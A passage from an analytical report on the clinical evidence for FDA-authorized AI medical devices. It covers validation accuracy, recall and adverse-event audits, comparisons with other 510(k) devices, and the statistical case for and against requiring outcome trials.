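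Small samples can also make software seem to vary more than it does. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* compares studies of one program that looks for lung clots on scans taken for other reasons. Its sensitivity was 82.5% in one study and 95.5% in another. The lower figure comes from only about 40 patients with clots, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

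Performance held up better for Anumana's electrocardiogram software, which is designed to detect a weak heart. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and Strom, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6% in 13,960 patients from four US sites. The company had developed the software on Mayo Clinic data and needed both sensitivity and specificity above 80%, according to Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm*. But the same results appear in the FDA summary, so the 2026 paper describes the test used for clearance, not a second, independent one.

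LumineticsCore, the diabetic eye exam, also did well in the trial behind its authorization. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in 900 people at 10 primary-care sites.

### From accuracy to patient outcomes

Testing accuracy at more hospitals doesn't show whether the software changed anyone's treatment. The VA study counted only bleeds that a radiologist had reported, so its figures don't measure how many of them the radiologist would have missed without CINA.

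The VA team found that radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read bleed-free scans that CINA had falsely flagged, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for those it had not. The extra 62 seconds per scan adds up to about 77 hours over 4,464 false alarms. Some of that time may be due to the scans themselves, because old strokes and calcium deposits can cause false alarms and also take radiologists longer to judge.

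Faster or better detection may also leave later care unchanged. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a prospective study of a brain-bleed tool by Savage and colleagues that found no improvement in detection or in how quickly radiologists finished their reports. Bark and colleagues found in another study that timely detection did not lead to faster escalation of treatment.

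Finding more disease doesn't always help patients either. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compares scans from a four-month period before one hospital introduced AI for lung clots with scans from the same four months a year later. The share of scans with a reported unexpected clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63%, although the software did not analyze 21.3% of the eligible scans in the later period. Most of the increase came from clots in the smaller, segmental arteries. The usual treatment is blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, so these patients could end up better or worse off. To find out, researchers would have to follow them and count later clots, bleeds and deaths.

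## Recalls and adverse event reports

If companies test AI devices too little before authorization, some of the resulting problems should appear in FDA records after the devices are sold. Several teams have linked the FDA's list of AI devices to recalls and to MAUDE, its database of reported malfunctions, injuries and deaths. They found that companies more often recall devices that have no clinical study. Scanners and other hardware may explain much of this difference, so it may not show that weak testing leads to recalls.

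### How many devices companies have recalled

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. Windecker and colleagues found 43 recalled devices out of 903, and Lin and colleagues found 40 out of 691. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted the recalls among 878 devices with 510(k) clearance, but not how many of those devices were recalled.

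| Audit | Devices | Recalls up to | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | November 3, 2024 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | August 31, 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not given | not given | 162 |

The audits cover largely the same devices, so their recall counts differ because of dates and how each team matched recalls to devices. Lin and colleagues matched recalls by FDA submission number. They checked for recalls only a few weeks before Lee and colleagues, who included 259 more devices, nearly all authorized after July 2023, and found 20 more with a recall. Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices have a recall in their first year. At that rate, the newer devices would account for about nine of the extra 20, and differences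 in matching probably explain the rest.

Earlier dates don't fully explain the lower count of 43 either. Three more months and 47 more devices would probably have added fewer than ten recalled devices, but the counts differ by 17.

Lee and colleagues don't describe their matching in detail, but it may have been looser, because their chart of the time from clearance to recall has a category for recalls that began before clearance. Such a recall would have to concern an earlier version of the product or a related one.

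The number of recalls depends even more on the counting rule. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one recall covering three scanners counts as three. Lin and colleagues report 113 recalls in one place and 111 in another, and the rows of their table add up to 112. One device, apparently a radiotherapy system, accounts for 27 of those recalls.

Recalled devices often stay in use, so it is misleading that Windecker and colleagues label only the other 860 devices "available for clinical use".

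### When recalls happen and what causes them

Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 79 (43.4%) began within a year of clearance, which they describe as about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This share exaggerates how much more common early recalls are, because many AI devices are new and a device cleared in 2023 had no time to have a late recall. In the paper's survival estimates, which account for this, 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk was therefore highest in the first year, at 3.4%, then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

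When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

Lee and colleagues sorted the events by the cause that the manufacturer gave:

| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

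The other two events presumably belong to a fifth category, changes made after the device went on sale.

Many faults besides an AI getting a diagnosis wrong can cause a "diagnostic or measurement error." Lin and colleagues give an example for each of their 40 recalled devices, and several have nothing to do with AI. Lubricating grease in two machines could leave spots or lines on head scans. A faulty locking mechanism stopped two others from scanning. The handle of one probe might crack, and one laboratory test gave false negatives because of weak reagent packs.

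Of the recalls, 75% were attributed to software, but this includes ordinary software faults. One program could open another patient's scan during a comparison, one logged the same blood sugar reading twice, and two systems were slow to start. Only one of the 40 examples, "low sensitivity", seems to describe a detector that missed disease. A few others, such as incorrect measurements, might involve the AI. The table gives only a brief example for each device, so it could leave out AI faults, especially for the device with 27 recalls.

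The root causes recorded by the FDA don't show how many recalls were due to the AI. Chen and colleagues found that "software design" accounted for 68 of 162 recalls (42%), but this category doesn't separate the AI from the rest of the program. For another 37 recalls, the company was still investigating the cause.

### Clinical studies and the risk of recall

Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to test which kinds of device were more likely to be recalled. The outcome was whether a device had been recalled, and the model estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of a recall while holding the others constant. The characteristics were validation status, type of manufacturer, specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

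Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of those without it would. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall of devices from private companies (confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6).

Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that companies don't run clinical studies because the FDA doesn't require them, and called this "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Dai also said that the vast majority of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. The same is true of devices that weren't recalled. In the audit by Windecker and colleagues, 39 of the 43 recalled devices (91%) had no reported prospective study, compared with 811 of the other 860 (94%).

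The model has no variable for hardware, which could affect both testing and recalls. Suppose a company adds an AI noise filter to a CT scanner. It can test the filter on a phantom, so the FDA summary may report no clinical study. A fault in any of the scanner's parts, such as the X-ray tube or the moving table, can lead to a recall. Stroke software sold on its own has no such parts, and companies usually test it on archived scans, which counts as a clinical study. The scanner would be more likely than the software to have a recall and less likely to have a study, even if studies did nothing to prevent recalls.

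This example is realistic, since about a quarter of the entries Alshahrani analyzed are imaging systems. It may also help explain the result for public companies, because large listed firms such as GE and Siemens make many of the scanners. Their products are also widely used, so more people could notice a fault. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that investors may push companies to launch too quickly, but they did not test this.

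In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the role of hardware using the 903 devices from the earlier audit. The table combines recall rates from the two papers.

| Group | Devices | Recalled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| – prospective, including randomized | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
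| – retrospective | 193 | 1 | 0.5% |
| – design not stated | 259 | 8 | 3.1% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software and hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

These figures appear to support the link between missing studies and recalls. Devices with no study or an unclear record had about 3.1 times the odds of a recall, close to the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues reported.

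Devices with a prospective study had a recall rate of 7.5%, compared with 0.5% for devices with a retrospective study. If better evidence prevented recalls, the prospective group should have had the lower rate. The numbers are small, but a gap this wide in this direction would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. A likely reason for the gap is that companies test software on archived scans but have to try many physical devices on new patients. The type of product would then affect both the type of study and the risk of recall.

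Neither paper reports how many of the devices with a clinical study include hardware, so we can't tell directly how much of the difference in recalls hardware explains. The table shows what the split between devices with hardware and software alone would have to be. It assumes that only hardware affects the risk, with recall rates of 12.1% for devices that include it and 2.1% for software alone.

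| Share with hardware, devices with a study | Share with hardware, all other devices | Recall rate of the others relative to those with a study |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 1.0 times |
| 15% | 41% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 47% | 2.2 times |
| 5% | 54% | 2.9 times |

The recall rate was 2.9 times as high among devices without a confirmed study (7.5% compared with 2.6%). Hardware could explain the whole gap only if about 5% of the devices with a study included it, compared with more than half of the others. With a less extreme split, such as 15% and 41%, hardware would explain about half of the gap. Ren and colleagues cite a copy of the dataset on GitHub, so another team could count the devices with hardware in each group. It could also compare recall rates among software-only devices, although with only 14 recalls the result would be imprecise.

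### A model that includes hardware

Ren and colleagues modeled the time from authorization to recall. They reported hazard ratios, which compare recall rates between two groups among devices not yet recalled. A ratio of 2 means that one group's rate is twice the other's. Unlike a model of only whether a device was recalled, this method accounts for how long each device had been on sale, which ranged from weeks to years.

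After adjustment for hardware and more than two dozen other variables, devices with unclear study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.84 to 3.52. Devices that combine software and hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 compared with software alone (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66).

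The paper presents the result for unclear information as evidence of a higher risk, but its standard for evidence was low. It required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which leaves up to a 20% chance of no increase. The paper doesn't list devices explicitly described as having no study among those with a higher risk, though they should have shown the effect at least as clearly if missing studies caused recalls.

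For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% if the device had a clinical study, 4.9% if it had none and 5.4% if the record was unclear. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely. For a device with a study, for example, the interval runs from 1.2% to 12.7%.

Studies may still make a difference, though. Before adjustment, the recall rate for devices with unclear information was 2.8 times the rate for devices with a study. Adjustment lowered that ratio to 1.39, and hardware may not account for the whole drop. The model is built on the assumption that most of its variables have little effect, so it pulls weakly supported estimates toward 1. This protects against false findings when there are only 43 recalled devices, but it can also hide a real effect.

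The model also adjusts for problems reported after the device went on sale. Suppose a company skips a clinical study, users then report wrong results, and the company recalls the device. Adjusting for those reports removes part of the effect of skipping the study from the estimate. Some of these variables are also close to being recalls themselves. Devices that appeared only in European field safety notices had a hazard ratio of 4.28. A field safety notice is a manufacturer's announcement of a corrective action, so it may describe the same event as the US recall.

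The abstract states that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls", which goes beyond the data. Twelve of the 43 recalled devices had a report of a usage problem, more than for any other type of problem, but the researchers did not establish that those problems led to the recalls.

The evidence that hardware raises the risk of recall is much stronger than the evidence that missing studies do. Missing studies could still have a moderate effect, since the interval includes a tripling of the rate. It is also unclear which recalls a clinical study could have prevented. A test on 300 archived scans might reveal low sensitivity, but not grease in a scanner or a program that opens the wrong patient's file.

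Recall counts also miss some problems that better testing might prevent. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices have had software updates. Many of these updates were probably routine improvements, but a company may also have fixed a weak algorithm this way without the fix appearing in the recall database.

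### Adverse event reports

Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports in MAUDE for 36 of their 691 devices (5.2%). Of these reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death. Companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices, compared with 26 of the 655 without a report.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, counted 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 devices with 510(k) clearance. Of these, 857 were for malfunctions, 84 for injuries and two for deaths. Nearly two-thirds of the reports were about two products. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes had 319, mostly for misidentifications, and DarioHealth's blood sugar monitor had 275, mainly for incorrect readings.

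The paper reports that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. This seems too high, because the four product types with the most reports account for only 776 of the 943 reports (82%). Either way, a microbe identifier and a blood sugar monitor dominate the total, so it is weak evidence about the radiology software that makes up most of the FDA list.

A large number of reports doesn't mean that a product is dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often people use each device, and that a manufacturer may have many reports because it is careful about filing them. Some of DarioHealth's reports describe user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. Conversely, WAVE, a remote monitoring system, had only two reports, but both were reports of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

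The classification of a report as a death or injury can also be misleading. Both reports classified as deaths concern users of the DarioHealth monitor, and neither indicates that the device was involved. One report classified as an injury concerns HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. A patient had a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent care. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the problem to an analyst's mistake rather than the software.

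Reports often contain too little information to tell whether AI contributed to an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviews 429 reports on AI devices. The reviewers judged 108 (25.2%) to be potentially related to AI, and 148 (34.5%) had too little information to decide. The share related to AI could therefore be anything up to about 60%. None of the 943 reports in the larger set gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date.

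Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described harm and 4% a near miss. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes people whose home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The monitors could not detect heart attacks and were not meant to, but some users delayed seeking care because of the normal result. Testing the algorithm's accuracy on heart rhythms would not have revealed this problem.

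### Why MAUDE misses wrong and missed diagnoses

Babic and colleagues' table of adverse event reports lists two for ContaCT's product code, one malfunction and one injury. By 2026, 85 later clearances shared that code. For comparison, in little more than a year, the brain-bleed detector in the Department of Veterans Affairs test missed about 400 bleeds that radiologists had reported.

Those misses may not have hurt anyone, because radiologists read every scan. But the contrast shows that MAUDE is a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Detection software that misses one bleed in ten may be performing as its FDA summary describes, so a single miss may not count as a malfunction.

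Predictions expressed as probabilities are even harder to judge one at a time. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device could be at fault, or the patient could be among the 20% who would be healthy even if the device were well calibrated. If the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated. But MAUDE collects individual reports, and no single report would show this.

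An error gets reported only if someone notices it and connects it to the device. A radiologist who spots a bleed that the software missed will usually treat the patient without reporting the miss. If the radiologist misses it too, the error may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse, and even then the missed alert may not be considered. A doctor who finds a tool useless may ignore it rather than report it. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that reporting is mandatory for manufacturers but optional for health professionals and patients, who are often the first to see a wrong result.

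Hospitals could find these errors by comparing a device's output with final diagnoses across all their patients, as the Veterans Affairs researchers did. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on changes in where and on whom a device is used, and on checks that it treats similar patients alike. Lin and colleagues suggest linking FDA surveillance to electronic health records and counting missed diagnoses and unnecessary biopsies as adverse events.

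## Whether outcome trials are the right test, and how other devices compare

Recall rates and the figure of 3 in 1,357 are hard to judge without knowing how non-AI devices compare. None of the audits has a full comparison group of such devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues list this as a limitation because it leaves open whether the gap in evidence is specific to AI. A rough comparison using other research suggests that the gap has more to do with 510(k) clearance than with AI.

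### Clinical data in other 510(k) submissions

The FDA doesn't expect clinical data from most 510(k) applicants. According to FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance, many companies can show substantial equivalence with laboratory tests alone. Asking them for more would conflict with a legal duty to keep requirements to the "least burdensome". The draft describes four situations in which clinical data may be necessary:

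- The new device has different indications from the predicate.
- It uses different technology.
- Laboratory and animal tests can't settle whether the two are equivalent.
- Someone has identified a new or greater risk with the predicate.

Figures on how often companies submit clinical data are hard to find. The Gray Sheet's *Clinical data required in 10% of 510(k)s, ODE Director Alpert says* gives a figure from the FDA's head of device evaluation, but the article is undated and probably from the 1990s. *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization of digital medical devices* (Everhart, Foroughi and colleagues, 2026) reports only that companies "rarely" use human clinical data to show equivalence.

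*Inclusion of patient-reported outcome instruments in US FDA medical device marketing authorizations* (Matts, Webber and colleagues, 2022), a study by FDA staff, found 302 510(k) clearances with clinical trial data posted from October 2014 to September 2020. It doesn't give the total number of clearances, but *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) counted an average of 2,825 a year between 2008 and 2017. Six years at that rate would produce about 17,000, so the 302 would be about 1.8%. This more recent estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the older figure of 10%, since the FDA's draft also counts medical records, registries and published reports on similar devices as clinical data.

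Matts and colleagues then read 201 of the 302 summaries, leaving out most laboratory tests and clearances without a summary. In 42% of them, the company had used a patient-reported outcome, such as a questionnaire about pain or quality of life. That is about 84 clearances, or 0.5% of the 17,000.

| Evidence | AI devices | All 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Any clinical data | 56% (Windecker and colleagues) | About 10% (The Gray Sheet) |
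| Clinical trial | 2.5% (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | About 1.8% (Matts and colleagues) |
| Patient outcomes in FDA documents | 0.4% (Lin and colleagues) | At least 0.5% (Matts and colleagues) |

The rows are based on different kinds of record, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The 0.5% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out deaths and other outcomes that doctors record. Still, AI devices don't look much worse than 510(k) devices in general.

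Their much better result in the first row is misleading. For software that reads scans, a test on archived images counts as clinical data but is really the equivalent of a bench test. A company needs patients' X-rays to test a fracture detector, whereas it can test a bone screw by bending it in a laboratory until it breaks.

Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast AI tools with drugs and implantable devices, which they say nobody can adopt without proof of clinical impact. That is broadly true of new drugs but not of many implants. Everhart and colleagues counted 14,001 implantable devices among the 47,712 that reached the market through 510(k) or De Novo between 2005 and 2024 in the eight largest specialties.

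### Recall rates at the same age

Two of the audits seem to disagree about whether AI devices are recalled more often than others. Lin and colleagues write that AI devices have a lower recall rate than other 510(k) devices. But Lee and colleagues reported that 43% of AI device recalls came early, about double the usual share.

Both statements can be true because Lin and colleagues report the share of devices that had a recall, while Lee and colleagues report the share of recalls that came early. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 1,000 AI devices have a recall, 43% of them in the first year, and 110 of 1,000 other devices have one, 22% of them in the first year. The AI devices have fewer recalls and about twice the share of early ones, but the number of early recalls is almost the same (26 and 24).

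Both comparisons come from other papers, not from the audit's own data. Lin and colleagues cite earlier papers, several of them on surgical and implantable devices. Lee and colleagues cite Dubin and colleagues, who show the timing of first recalls as a curve but don't state what share came in the first year.

Lin and colleagues seem to be right about the totals. Dubin and colleagues found that 3,012 of 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearance (10.7%) had been recalled, compared with about 6% in the AI audits. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall rate of 11.1% for all 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023.

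But those devices had been on the market for much longer. The median follow-up in the newer study was 9.6 years, while about a third of the AI devices that Lee and colleagues examined had been on sale for less than two years. Short follow-up lowers the total number of recalls and raises the share that happen early. If the risk of recall were the same every year, devices followed for ten years would have about 10% of their recalls in the first year, and devices followed for two and a half years would have about 40%.

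It is therefore better to compare devices of the same age. In the table, the AI figures come from the survival estimates by Lee and colleagues. The other two columns are rough. They spread the nine-year recall risk that Dubin and colleagues found for all 510(k) devices (12.6%) evenly over the years, and assume a rate 57% higher for radiology. (That was the gap between radiology and orthopedics, where the share of devices recalled matched the average.)

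| Years since authorization | AI devices | All 510(k) devices | Radiology devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 7.2% | 11.1% |

AI devices appear to have slightly more recalls than the average 510(k) device of the same age. But radiology devices are a fairer comparison, since they make up about three-quarters of the AI list, and AI devices appear to have more recalls than radiology devices only in the first year.

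Even that difference may not be real, because recalls of other devices probably cluster early too. If Lee and colleagues are right that the share of recalls in the first year is twice as high for AI devices as usual, about 22% of other devices' recalls come in the first year. The first-year risk would then be roughly 2.3% for all 510(k) devices and 3.5% for radiology devices, about the same as for AI devices.

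The low overall recall rate for AI devices may largely reflect how many of them are software alone. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 12.1% for AI devices with hardware, close to the 11.1% for all 510(k) devices. But nearly three-quarters of the AI devices were software alone, and these had far fewer recalls. In the wider market, Everhart and colleagues could identify only 1.9% of devices as stand-alone software, although their keyword search probably missed some.

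The causes of AI recalls also resemble those of other software recalls. Chen and colleagues attribute 42% of AI recalls to software design, compared with 32% for software-related devices and 6% for all 510(k) devices. Software design and device design together account for 50% of AI recalls and 47% of recalls of software-related devices.

None of this shows whether more trials would mean fewer recalls. In the study by Dubin and colleagues, devices with premarket approval, which normally requires a clinical trial, had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. This is probably because the FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest products, such as pacemakers. Recalls can also be trivial. Dhawan and colleagues cite a recall of two lasers whose labels lacked a required "DANGER" symbol.

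### The argument for outcome trials, and the replies

Other devices also lack outcome trials, but that doesn't make the trials unnecessary. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a tool should be judged by whether it improves patients' health. Surrogate endpoints can't establish that, as illustrated by the null result in the large trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index.

They also argue that companies have little reason to run such trials voluntarily. A trial costs money, takes years and might fail. Investors value a start-up largely on whether it has FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps.

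One reply is that medicine usually judges diagnostic tests on accuracy. Matts and colleagues excluded most laboratory tests from their study because companies often evaluate them on samples rather than patients. Relying on accuracy can be reasonable. If doctors already know that treating a brain bleed early helps, and new software finds the same bleeds as a radiologist but sooner, there is a good case that patients will benefit.

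The case is weaker when the software finds different patients, such as those with small lung clots, because the evidence for treating large clots may not apply to them. Accuracy is also a poor guide if nobody knows how staff will respond to the alerts.

A second reply is that treatment comes between a test and the patient's outcome, which dilutes the test's effect. Suppose 100,000 people have a scan and 10,000 of them have a disease. Software raises the share of cases found from 90% to 95%, so doctors treat another 500 people. Treatment cuts the risk of death from 20% to 15%, which prevents 25 deaths among those 500 people.

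Saving 25 lives is worthwhile, but total deaths fall only from 1,550 to 1,525. A trial would need about 3.8 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers could run a far smaller trial by randomizing only patients about whom the software and the radiologist disagree, but doctors would have to leave a possible disease untreated in half of those patients.

Software also changes during a trial, and Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that the tested version may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. How much this matters depends on the change. If a stroke tool still sends the same alert to the same people and the new version is at least as accurate, the old result probably still applies. A new alarm threshold is more of a problem because it changes how many false alerts staff receive.

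Some products hardly need an outcome trial. An algorithm that removes noise from an MRI image doesn't affect treatment if radiologists see the same things in the image as before. Yet Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require registered prospective trials before clearance for all class II and III AI devices, which would include nearly every noise filter on the list. They did not record how autonomous each device is or how closely doctors supervise it, so their data can't show which devices most need a trial.

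The replies are convincing for a noise filter but much less so for software that recommends treatment, works without a doctor or finds disease that doctors used to miss. Even among such software, not every product would need its own trial. If one stroke tool had been shown to reduce disability, a competitor could reasonably rely on that result after matching its accuracy and speed. A chain of predicates ought to work this way, but the chain that began with ContaCT rests on an accuracy test.

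### Testing the proposal for 500 and 2,000 patients

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence:

| Stage | Timing | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | Before clearance | Retrospective test on diverse data, with patient demographics reported |
| Phase 1 | Around clearance | Prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care, measuring safety and usability |
| Phase 2 | After clearance | Trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centers, measuring patient-centered outcomes, with results for subgroups |

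Phase 0 is close to what many companies already do, except for the demographic reporting. The paper describes it as filling "the absence of any pre-clearance evidence standard". That overstates the gap, because the FDA already sets testing rules for some types of device, including stroke alerts.

Phase 1 would be a bigger change. The authors justify 500 patients by noting that most of the 34 trials they found were smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. Five hundred patients would be enough to measure false alarms. If 450 of them are healthy and specificity is 95%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. But with only 50 sick patients, the margin on a sensitivity of 90% would be about eight points. And if none of the 500 patients suffered a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

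The minimum of 2,000 patients for Phase 2 is harder to defend. The authors say that trials of this scale could detect differences in patient-centered outcomes across subgroups. Whether that is true depends on how common the outcome is. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

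Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have the outcome without and with the device. Suppose 2.0% of patients normally die and the device lowers this to 1.6%, which would be an impressive result for software. Each group would then need 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300 patients, for a total of nearly 35,000.

A trial with 2,000 patients would have, on average, 20 deaths in one group and 16 in the other. It would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the benefit, so a company whose device saves lives would probably get a null result.

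The next table shows what 2,000 patients could settle if researchers split them into two equal groups. The rates without the device are illustrative.

| Outcome | Rate without the device | Rate with the device that the trial could detect | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in a low-risk group | 2% | 0.6% | 70% |
| Serious complication | 10% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Hospital readmission | 20% | 15.2% | 24% |
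| Death or dependence after a severe stroke | 50% | 43.8% | 12% |

A trial of 2,000 patients would work better for outcomes measured on a scale. It could detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation in a quality-of-life score, which is 2.5 points if the standard deviation is 20. The trial could therefore answer questions about symptoms, daily function and fairly common events, but it could show an effect on rare deaths only if the device prevented most of them.

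Detecting an effect in a subgroup would take many more patients. If a minority group makes up 15% of the participants, the trial includes 300 people from that group. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect among them only if their readmissions fell from 20% to about 9%.

Randomizing hospitals instead of patients also reduces a trial's statistical power, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. With 20 hospitals of 100 patients each and a modest similarity within hospitals (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 randomized individually.

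Trials in Taiwan and China showed that it is feasible to enroll far more than 2,000 patients, but this isn't feasible for every device. Even with 2,000 patients each, trials for the 335 authorizations of 2025 would need 670,000 participants. It would make more sense to require a set level of statistical power to detect a stated benefit, and only for devices likely to change treatment, than to require the same minimum number of patients for every device.

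### What the FDA has asked for

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules and guidance already cover design, transparency, software changes and monitoring after sale. One tool is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Abulibdeh and colleagues call this a starting point and would add strict version records, checks for falling accuracy and rules for when to retest a device. But they point out that the existing requirements don't include a registered trial of patient outcomes.

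In 2026 the FDA began an experiment that involves patient outcomes. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a program for digital devices, with or without AI, that help treat certain chronic conditions. The program is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare model that makes recurring payments for managing those conditions and, according to a Medicare official quoted by the FDA, rewards measurable health improvements.

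The pilot lets a manufacturer ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while patients in ACCESS use its device. The manufacturer can also ask for relief from the rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, it collects data on how the device performs and eventually uses that data to apply for authorization. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible.

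The FDA plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: two for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one for chronic muscle and joint pain, and one for depression and anxiety. The first participant, announced on July 22, 2026, was Dexcom, whose program combines glucose readings with AI-generated advice. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot.

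The Becker's Behavioral Health article *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the pilot's first four participants, Cadence Solutions and Limbic, use generative AI, for which the FDA has no formal guidance. Cadence's tool helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, so it comes much closer to directing treatment than most software on the FDA device list.

The pilot could produce useful evidence, but it may not show whether the devices work. The FDA suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan for patient outcomes and regular reports, for example every six months, but it does not mention a control group. People who join a program because their blood pressure is high will tend to have a lower reading next time even if the device does nothing, so the improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the device.

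Some of the results, such as blood pressure and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar that Dexcom's program may help to lower), would also be surrogates under the definition that Abulibdeh and colleagues used. Symptoms of depression or chronic pain could count as patient-centered outcomes. Because all four areas concern managing chronic conditions, the pilot offers little for the radiology software that makes up most of the list.

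## The same measures compared across years

The evidence for AI devices could be getting better even if most of them fall short of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues want. Comparisons across years are more reliable when one team made them within a single study. Lining up different audits by date gives misleading results.

### The audits on one scale

The table covers three audits of FDA summaries, and each percentage is a share of all the devices in that audit. The 95% Wilson intervals account for chance, which matters most when counts are small, but not for the possibility that teams would classify the same document differently.

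| Measure | Audit | Devices | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective or randomized test stated | Wu and colleagues | 4 of 130 | 3.1% | 1.2–7.6% |
| | Lin and colleagues | 53 of 691 | 7.7% | 5.9–9.9% |
| | Windecker and colleagues | 53 of 903 | 5.9% | 4.5–7.6% |
| Multi-site testing not reported | Wu and colleagues | 93 of 130 | 71.5% | 63.3–78.6% |
| Number of sites missing | Wu and colleagues | 89 of 130 | 68.5% | 60.0–75.8% |
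| | Lin and colleagues | 564 of 691 | 81.6% | 78.6–84.3% |
| Sample size missing | Wu and colleagues | 59 of 130 | 45.4% | 37.1–54.0% |
| | Lin and colleagues | 368 of 691 | 53.3% | 49.5–56.9% |
| Results for patient subgroups | Wu and colleagues | 17 of 130 | 13.1% | 8.3–19.9% |
| | Lin and colleagues | 60 of 691 | 8.7% | 6.8–11.0% |

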